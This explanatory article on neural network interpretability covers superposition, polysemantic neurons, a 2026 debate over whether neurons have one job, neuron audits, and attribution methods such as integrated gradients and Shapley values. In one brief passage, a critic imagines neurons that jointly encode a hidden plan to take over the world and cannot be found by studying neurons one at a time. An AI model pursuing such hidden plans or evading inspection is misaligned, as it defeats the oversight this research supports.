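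$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\right)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2.$$

The first part is the loss from representing a concept badly or not at all, and the second is the loss from interference. I is a concept's importance. We can compare the pentagon with giving each neuron one concept and dropping the other three. We assume that all five concepts are equally important and b is zero. Dropping three concepts gives a loss of 3. Without ReLU, the pentagon has a loss of 7.5, which is worse than dropping three concepts, because the overlaps of −0.81 also count as errors. With ReLU, the pentagon's loss is only 0.95, and the longer directions and the subtraction reduce that to zero.

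In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, networks learned these arrangements on their own during training. When concepts were common, a network with two hidden units stored only the two most important of five concepts. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon. The switch between not storing a concept, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension was abrupt.

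Larger networks have room for many more concepts, because a space with n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues also showed that a network can do simple calculations, such as taking absolute values, on concepts in superposition. But they used artificial data with concepts they had chosen themselves, and they say it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks. They suspect that the neat geometry is partly a quirk of the toy model.

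If real networks work this way, Ramsey and colleagues' argument is weaker, because "Paris" would be a separate item even though no neuron is devoted to it. The argument would still have some force, because it was about beliefs stored in the weights, whereas a direction describes a concept that is active now.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

In the pentagon, neuron 1 has a positive activation for "Paris", "music" and "tax". Anyone who studied only this neuron would call it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe, though people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably.

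A neuron can respond to several concepts even when the network stores no more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons store two concepts, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts don't interfere with each other because their directions are at right angles. A researcher could rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees to put one concept on each axis. No rotation can do that for five concepts in two neurons, so researchers need a list of more directions than there are neurons. They train sparse autoencoders to learn such a list.

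A neuron may also look polysemantic because it tracks one thing that the researcher doesn't recognise. A neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would respond both to heating and to the mixing of two gases, which would seem unrelated to someone who had never studied thermodynamics. Evidence from 2026 has also led some researchers to doubt that superposition is the main reason neurons in language models are polysemantic.

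In the toy network, the question of what neuron 1 represents has no good answer, because turning the whole pentagon by 10 degrees changes both neurons' activations but leaves every overlap, and so every output, unchanged. Elhage and colleagues argue that interpreting single neurons makes sense only where something in the design sets them apart. In a transformer's MLP blocks, neurons are set apart by the function applied to each one separately. The residual stream has nothing similar, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

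### The same argument about brains

Neuroscientists have argued over local and distributed codes too. In the most extreme local code, a hypothetical neuron called a "grandmother cell" responds only to one's grandmother. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons in people with epilepsy that seemed almost this selective. One neuron responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and another responded both to photographs of Halle Berry and to her written name. But no experiment can show a patient every possible picture, so the neurons may have responded to other things as well.

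A much larger study in mice supports a mostly distributed view. Lorenzo Posani, Shuqi Wang and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the cortex. They published the study in Nature in July 2026, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*. The mice turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen for a reward. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, the researchers checked whether neurons with similar responses formed distinct groups. They found such groups in primary sensory areas, such as the one for vision. Elsewhere they found no distinct groups, and most neurons responded to a mixture of things.

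All the recordings came from one simple task, and Stefano Fusi, a senior author, told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations. The study shows that most of these neurons respond to mixtures, as polysemantic neurons do. It doesn't show superposition, which would require the mouse brain to store more concepts than it has neurons.

Columbia's Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* reports that the researchers could often tell which region a neuron came from by its responses, even though neurons in the same region rarely behaved alike. A region can therefore have a recognisable job even when none of its individual neurons does. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues described a similar arrangement, which they called "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", with separate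 modules for different kinds of things and a distributed code inside each one.

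## Does an individual neuron have one job?

From about 2020, much of the field came to believe that many neurons do several unrelated jobs. The standard example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described one of its neurons that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also found that the signal from a neuron that detected cars seemed to spread, in the next layer, across neurons that mainly detected dogs. They took this, the original example of superposition, to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

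Researchers often work out what a neuron in a language model does by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for a common theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the theme can depend on where the passages come from. In BERT, an early language model, a neuron's top sentences from one collection of text could suggest a single, simple concept, while those from another collection suggested a different one. Each collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so a researcher who uses just one may miss other things the neuron does.

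In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tried to measure how many neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 307,200 neurons, have a clear description. GPT-4 read passages with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7, the level at which a description accounts for about half of the variation in the activation. This was the most generous measure, because the test included passages that activated the neuron strongly. On random passages alone, the share was 0.2%.

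*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In the small model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not suggest any hypothesis about what it did. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), however, reported clear cases of both single-meaning neurons and superposition. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published machine-written descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These scored about as highly as a human expert's in automated tests. But most tools at the time still worked with learned combinations of neurons rather than individual neurons.

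### Cats, cars and V-shapes

Cammarata, who had also started the OpenAI project behind the 1.7% figure, later moved to Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence.

In the essay, Cammarata looks again at the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron and, after a few seconds, decides that they share a V-shape. Many other images fit this reading. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

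These extra images are better evidence than the description alone. An ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two things, so a unifying description is convincing only if it predicts cases that weren't used to devise it. "V-shape" gives us reason to expect a response to a pool table, which "cats and cars" does not. The old description is still true, though. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars. Whether it has one job or at least two depends on whether we describe the shape or list the objects.

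Cammarata also reinterprets the car signal that seemed to spread into dog neurons. If the network had stored "car" in a combination of those neurons, some later neuron should recover it. Cammarata found none that did, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure needed to do so. According to the essay, the connections show ordinary generalisation, in which neurons detect something that cars and dogs share. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a passage in which Cammarata counts more than a hundred InceptionV1 neurons that each detect a pose, whether of a car, a dog or something else.

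### Does a smaller network pack more into each neuron?

The last layer of InceptionV1 had been especially hard to interpret, and researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in it. Cammarata suspected a flaw in the network's design and retrained it with changes that other researchers had made to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

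The retraining allowed a test of superposition as an explanation. If networks mix unrelated things in one neuron because they run out of neurons, smaller networks should do this more. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and did not find this. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, so one car neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds.

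This result is evidence against superposition as the main cause of messy neurons in InceptionV1, because the design changed but the number of neurons did not. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have many more concepts to represent than an image classifier does. Concepts could also still overlap in a transformer's residual stream, where neurons' contributions have to share space even if every neuron has one job.

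Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new jobs during training, each related to an earlier one. For example, one language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, because "diy" contains "iy" and stands for "do it yourself". But "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its jobs were unrelated.

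Under superposition, many different ways of grouping concepts into neurons would work almost equally well, so knowing which concepts share a neuron would tell a researcher very little. Recursive generalization implies that each grouping has a reason, which researchers may be able to find by watching the neuron develop. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 design, which still produced messy deep layers, and followed the least understandable neurons through training. They had spread into neighbouring concepts, not arbitrary ones.

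Poor tools can also make a neuron's responses look more mixed than they are. Thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a leading language model that mostly responded to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. Cammarata concludes that calling a neuron polysemantic often describes the observer's lack of an explanation more than the neuron. That is a fair warning, but it makes the claim that a neuron has one job hard to disprove, since one can always suppose that a unifying explanation exists but hasn't been found.

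### Why 1.7% and 90% measure different things

Cammarata estimates, from a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

To see what a pole is, we need to look at how neurons work in many recent language models. Such a neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, the gate and the up value, and combines them:

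$$\text{activation} = \mathrm{SiLU}(\text{gate}) \times \text{up}, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU barely changes large positive numbers and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. With a gate of 3, an up value of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and an up value of −2 gives about −5.7. With a gate of −3, either up value gives an activation of only about 0.3 in size. So the neuron can be strongly active in two opposite ways, positive and negative, which are called its poles. A positive activation adds the neuron's fixed vector to the residual stream, and a negative activation subtracts it.

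Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look a little cleaner. If a neuron's positive pole responds to tax law and its negative pole to recipes, the audit counts two poles with one job each, although the neuron has two jobs. The finding about 90% of poles therefore doesn't show that 90% of neurons have one job.

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. This result helps connect the old and new figures.

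| | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | A description predicts the activations, with a correlation above 0.7 | 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata's recheck, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% of 500 neurons |
| Cammarata's audit, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | One main job, with offshoots allowed | About 90% of poles |

The first two rows concern the same network, so the jump from 1.7% to 70% reflects a change in the test and the tools, not newer models having cleaner neurons. Chance in choosing the 500 neurons would typically move the result by only a few percentage points, too little to explain the jump.

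The two tests can give different results for the same neuron. Cammarata describes one in Qwen3-32B that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. An auditor could reasonably say that it has one main job, so it could pass the 2026 test. But it could fail the 2023 test, because GPT-4, if given only the description "the Titanic", would guess zero for all the passages about steam engines, and each wrong guess would lower the correlation.

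Thezvi also says that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. To find out how much of the rise is due to better tools, researchers could write new descriptions of the GPT-2 XL neurons and score them by the 2023 method.

Cammarata warns against relying too much on a single score, because the share of poles with one job depends on what counts as "one thing" (such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one) and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. In small samples restricted to strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. The remaining few per cent could still matter, because Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles, and 2% to 4% of those poles is between 65,000 and 130,000.

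### Can researchers ignore weak activations?

If weak activations affect what a model does, an audit that looks mostly at strong ones will miss part of a neuron's job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each time the model processed text, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

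For example, if the original loss were 2, the model would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 13.5%. A 2.9% increase in the loss would lower that to about 12.8%.

A neuron that is weak on one passage may be strong on the next, so this does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless. The result still leaves 7,800 of every 100,000 activations to explain. An average over ordinary text can also conceal damage to a particular skill. Tigges and colleagues treat the model's reasoning separately and describe restoring it with "double-negative" activations, which suggests that some weak activations matter for reasoning. Still, the experiment gives researchers a good reason to start with the strong activations. The paper finds that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

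The range of a neuron's activation can also help separate its jobs. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider and colleagues (2025) studied language models that classify text and found that when one neuron responded to several concepts, its activation tended to fall in a different range for each. By changing the activation only within one concept's range, they could suppress that concept with less damage to the others.

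Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's jobs by tracing which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used its output, rather than just checking whether the passages that activate it looked alike. They grouped cases with similar connections into "modes", so two passages on different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in the computation. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more effect than the rest. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

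The team then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. They checked these descriptions in several ways:

- **Prediction.** A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when it had to tell such passages from random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to guess the neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off and put the guesses in its place. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If restoring the real strong activations would undo 10 units of damage, for example, the guesses would undo 7.3.
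- **Writing new text.** From the description, the agents could write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The prediction test is the easiest of these, since random text is rarely closely related to a given neuron. A description that mentioned only "American states" might still pick out passages about Colorado, although it would be wrong about Texas. The simulation test is more demanding, because the guesses have to be good enough for the rest of the network to use. It also gives a more precise result than a percentage of "interpretable" neurons. A short description captures most of what the network needs from a neuron's strong activations, but misses more than a quarter of the repairable effect.

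### What a neuron adds to the stream

Tigges and Cammarata work together at Goodfire, so results from other groups are valuable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that researchers can trace circuits with about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, asked what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it.

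One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in prompts about a password-cracking program and in prompts about the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and Christian tradition names John as the Gospel's author. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. The description of this neuron in Choi and colleagues' database doesn't mention John, because it covers only what activates the neuron.

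A neuron's outputs may be simpler than its inputs for a mechanical reason. Many inputs can activate a neuron, but as Shone and Dunlap note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, it writes only one fixed vector. The inputs can only change how much of that vector it adds, and whether it adds or subtracts it.

The vector itself is just a list of numbers, so Shone and Dunlap needed a way to translate it into words. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which other Anthropic researchers had introduced earlier in 2026. thezvi, in *No Space Like J-Space*, quotes its definition as the average causal effect that changes in a layer's residual stream have on the model's later outputs. In simplified form, if h is the stream at layer ℓ and w is a neuron's vector, the calculation is

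$$J_\ell = \text{average over many contexts of } \frac{\partial\,(\text{word scores})}{\partial h_\ell}, \qquad \text{reading} = J_\ell\, w.$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much a tiny change in each coordinate of the stream changes each word's score. Suppose we nudge the stream in the direction of w in three contexts, and the score for "John" rises by 2.1, 1.8 and 2.4, while the score for "bicycle" changes by 0.9, −1.1 and 0.2. The averages are 2.1 and 0. The lens therefore associates the vector with "John" and not with "bicycle", because the changes in the score for "bicycle" cancel out.

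Other experiments show that such readings can correspond to something the model uses. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable thanks to Anthropic's new Jacobian* describes an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had to say how many legs an animal has. When researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

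Using the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier studies had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to compare a neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 25. If the meaning stays roughly constant, researchers can tell when neurons in different layers are pushing the model towards the same word.

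Two weaknesses of the J-lens limit the first of these findings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of the contexts in the average are very noisy and distort the result. Their improved version sorts contexts into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. A more basic limit is that the lens translates vectors into words, and some of a model's work may have no word for it. The Decoder reports that when researchers suppressed the patterns the J-lens reads, Claude still wrote fluently but could no longer summarise or reason in several steps. The lens seems to miss most of whatever keeps the grammar correct, so a neuron could do a second job of that kind without appearing in the 1%.

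### What the critics dispute

Some OpenAI employees called Cammarata's essay a historic moment, while many interpretability specialists thought it was good work whose importance others were overstating. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, took a similar view in a comment quoted by IBTimes UK, calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

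One of Nanda's two main objections is that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The "iy" neuron shows why someone might think so. Its jobs have a common history, but anyone who wants to know what the neuron detects today still has to list them. Cammarata replies that the exact number of meanings matters less than why things share a neuron, and that a neuron with two or three meanings is best treated as having a few grouped ones.

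The three groups of researchers use different standards for "one job". Cammarata counts meanings that grew out of one another during training as one job. Tigges and colleagues look for a single role in the network's computation, and Shone and Dunlap look for a single concept in the output. The "John" neuron has one job by Shone and Dunlap's standard and two if we count the subjects of the passages that activate it. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "one job" means. The rest is about whether short descriptions predict what neurons do, and there the simulation test supports Cammarata's side more than any count of meanings can.

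Nanda also worries that even if researchers understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that their understanding is complete. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, might be part of a plan to take over the world. Studying each neuron separately would not reveal the plan.

Cammarata responds in the essay that explanations constrain one another, as the answers in a crossword do, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about. The case of the car and dog neurons suggests another reply. A combination of neurons can affect the output only if something later in the network responds to it, and researchers can search for whatever does. But the search would be enormous, because the neurons of Qwen3-32B form about 1.3 trillion pairs, and a harmful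 combination might involve many more than two neurons. Cammarata says it is highly speculative to think this approach might be most of what interpretability needs. Nanda's objection therefore still applies to anyone trying to prove that a model contains nothing dangerous, but it matters less for finding out what a particular neuron did.

### One job per neuron, or one neuron per job?

A neuron can have one job even when that job depends on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap's third finding is an example. When they studied how a model recalls facts, they usually had to change many neurons before it got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so each neuron's contribution could be interpreted even though no single neuron held the fact.

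An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A model has to name the author of the fourth Gospel, choosing between "John" and "Luke". Ten neurons each add 0.5 to John's lead. Some promote the name itself, and others promote the apostles or the Book of Revelation, which tradition links to John but not to Luke. The rest of the network lowers that lead by 1, so it is 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4, and the probability of "John" is about 98%.

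| Neurons switched off | John's lead | Probability of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | −0.5 | 38% |

All ten neurons have a clear job in producing the answer "John", but no single one is necessary. Switching off any one of them hardly changes the answer, and the model ranks "Luke" above "John" only when nine are off.

When neurons are easier to describe, a task may involve more of them. In Cammarata's image networks, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one divided the same work among several neurons, each more specific and easier to describe. Cammarata expects something similar for "deception" in language models and thinks the word is a useful starting point for what will turn out to be many smaller building blocks.

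A job can also depend on a single neuron that has other jobs. Suppose the neuron with a rare tornado mode were the only one that supplied the word "Colorado". An engineer who switched it off to stop the model from mentioning Colorado might also change what the model writes about tornadoes.

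## Can the credit for one output be divided among the parts?

We can know what a neuron usually does without knowing how much it contributed to a particular output. In the example of the fourth Gospel, ten neurons each added 0.5 to John's lead, so it was easy to give them equal credit. Attribution methods try to divide the credit for an output even when the effects of the parts don't simply add up. They give each input, neuron or layer a score for its share.

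### Three ways to calculate a score

Researchers developed most of these methods for inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the facts on a loan application. The simplest uses the gradient, which is how much the output changes per unit of a tiny change in an input. If F is the output and x_i is one input, the score is

$$\text{score}_i = x_i \times \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a neuron, we replace x_i with the neuron's activation, so the score is the gradient times the activation. This score estimates how much the output would fall if we set the neuron to zero, assuming that the gradient stays the same as the activation goes to zero. It also takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network produces the scores of all the neurons.

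Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a method that doesn't need that assumption. Integrated gradients start from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the input:

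$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough.

Shapley values are older than either method. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share what a group earns or spends among its members. Suppose a taxi home would cost Ann $12 and Ben $20, and Ann lives on Ben's route, so a shared taxi costs $20. If we count Ann first, she adds $12 to the fare and Ben adds $8. If we count Ben first, he adds $20 and she adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives $6 for Ann and $14 for Ben. With n members, the formula is

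$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where S is the set of members who come before i in a given order, and v is the value of a set. In a network, the members are the inputs, and v(S) is the output when every input outside S has its baseline value. Ten inputs already have 3,628,800 orders, so researchers usually estimate the average from a sample. SHAP, a popular tool for explaining predictions, approximates Shapley values.

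### Rules for a good score

It is hard to test a score directly, because nobody knows the true contributions. When a score looks wrong, the method may be at fault, but the network may also be doing something strange. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore wrote down rules, or axioms, that any reasonable method should satisfy. These are the main ones in their paper:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.
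- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a score other than zero.
- **Dummy.** A feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Linearity.** If a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that are interchangeable and have equal values get equal scores.
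- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they work inside.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy all six axioms. Multiplying the gradient by the input violates completeness and sensitivity, because the gradient can be zero at the real input even though the output changed between the baseline and that input. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate implementation invariance.

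The axioms still don't settle what the right score is. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and real values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the real values. The input that ends at 1 is always the smaller along that line, so it gets all the credit. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only symmetric method that follows a single path, but this doesn't rule out Shapley values, which average over many paths. They concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

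### From inputs to neurons and layers

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden neurons. Their score, called conductance, counts only the part of the inputs' credit that flows through neuron y:

$$\text{Cond}^y = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The product of the two gradients measures how a change in input i affects the output through the neuron.

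The conductances in any single hidden layer add up to the whole change in the output. This makes it easy to compare neurons within a layer, but the totals are useless for choosing between layers. If a network has ten layers and everything passes through each in turn, all ten get 100% of the credit. In a transformer, information in the residual stream can bypass a layer's MLP neurons, so those neurons can get less than 100%, but the full stream at any depth still gets 100%.

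Implementation invariance is also less relevant to neurons than to inputs. Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden neurons. Such differences are irrelevant under the axiom, but someone who asks which neuron was responsible is asking about them. Dhamdhere and colleagues call conductance mathematically natural, but they don't prove that it is the single best score.

Shapley values extend to neurons more directly, because any part that one can switch off can be a member of the group. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) treated the 17,216 filters (groups of hidden units with shared weights) of the image classifier Inception-v3 as the members. They switched off filters by fixing them at their average output, and v was the network's accuracy, so the scores describe how much each filter contributes to overall accuracy, not to one decision. To save time, they skipped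 the early members of each order, because a network with most of its filters missing gets almost everything wrong. They also concentrated on filters that might belong in the top 100. The same approach would work with layers as the members. Unlike conductance, it could give different layers different scores, but it would require running the network with whole layers switched off.

### The toy networks again

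The two toy networks from the first section show what these scores can miss. Neurons a and b are both on. In the OR network, either neuron is enough to produce an output of 1, while the AND network needs both. These are the scores for each neuron, with a baseline of zero where the method uses one:

| | OR network: min(1, a + b) | AND network: max(0, a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
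| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Gradient times activation matches the effect of ablating one neuron at a time. In the OR network, a + b is 2, well above the point where the output stops rising, so the gradients are zero and neither neuron gets credit. In the AND network, both gradients are 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output is 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues call these failures saturation and overshooting.

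Integrated gradients avoid both errors. As a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the OR network's output rises only in the first half of the path, and the AND network's output rises only in the second. The average gradient for each input is 0.5 in both networks, so the method can't distinguish inputs that back each other up from inputs that are both required.

Shapley values have the same problem, and with two neurons it is easy to see why:

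$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\big[v(a) - v(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(a,b) - v(b)\big].$$

The first bracket measures whether a is sufficient, and the second measures whether a is necessary when b is on. The brackets are 1 and 0 in the OR network, and 0 and 1 in the AND network. Averaging them loses the distinction that matters most to someone who wants to know what would happen without a.

A separate score can recover this information. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) defines the interaction between two members as the credit they get as a single unit, minus the credit each would get if the other were absent. In the OR network, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because the neurons duplicate each other. In the AND network, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, because neither neuron can produce the output alone. Reporting each neuron's share along with the interaction would describe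 both networks correctly.

Changing the baseline also changes the shares. Suppose again that each neuron is on for half of all inputs, independently of the other. We could start from zero, from each neuron's average activation of 0.5, or from all four combinations of on and off, averaging the results. In this example, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on each neuron's share for all three baselines:

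| Baseline | Share of each neuron, OR | Share of each neuron, AND |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both at 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average over the four combinations | 0.125 | 0.375 |

If we start with both neurons at 0.5, the OR network already outputs 1, so there is no change to divide. All these numbers are correct, but they answer different questions. Starting from zero explains why the output is 1 rather than what it would be with both neurons off, while averaging over the four combinations explains why it is higher than usual. We have to choose a comparison before we can divide the credit, as with the refused loan applicant who compares herself with a neighbour.

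Conductance also depends on how the earlier part of the network switches the neurons on. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that it is equivalent to integrated gradients along the path that the activations take, which may not be straight. Suppose one input rises from 0 to 1, turning a on during the first half and b during the second. In the OR network, the output reaches 1 before b starts to rise, so a gets all the credit. In the AND network, the output starts to rise only when b does, so b gets all of it. Both neurons end with an activation of 1 and are interchangeable in the formula for y. The scores of 1 and 0 reflect the order in which the neurons came on during this hypothetical rise, but readers couldn't tell that from the scores alone.

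### Is there a true share to find?

These disagreements might mean that researchers haven't found the right method yet, or that in some cases there is no right answer. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1974) made the second argument about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would not show who contributed more. Similarly, Lewontin thought it made no sense to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes and how many from his environment.

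Biologists had tried to avoid this problem by asking how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with variation in genes. Lewontin replied that this is a different question, and that its answer depends on the population. The share attributed to genes changes with the range of environments people live in, even if genes affect growth in the same way. Neuron a's share of the credit changes with the baseline for a similar reason. Lewontin wanted biologists to study the full table of outcomes for each combination of genes and environment. For the toy networks, the corresponding table lists the output with both neurons on, with each one off in turn, and with both off.

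The philosopher Elliott Sober developed the argument in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), using physics as a contrast. When two forces act on an object, each has an effect we can describe without mentioning the other, so it makes sense to ask how much each contributed. But in the AND network, neither neuron has any effect alone, so there are no separate effects to compare.

The argument applies only where causes interact. If y = 2a + b and both neurons are on, all three methods give 2 to a and 1 to b when they start from zero, and ablation gives the same result. Parts of real networks resemble this case. Chen and colleagues found that the connections that contributed most in GPT-2 small had effects that added up. The residual stream is also a sum, so we can measure how much each neuron adds directly to a word's score, apart from normalisation. But the size of a neuron's contribution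 depends on earlier parts, as the "Prize" neuron depended on its attention head, so the bricks-and-mortar problem still applies to dividing credit between the neuron and those parts.

Defenders of Shapley values can accept all of this and reply that a split can be fair even if no fact determines it. Charging Ann $6 of the taxi fare is reasonable, though nothing about the taxi makes that share hers. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) similarly presents the method as a way to remove the arbitrariness of counting members in any one order. Integrated gradients also correspond to a rule that economists use to share the cost of a project.

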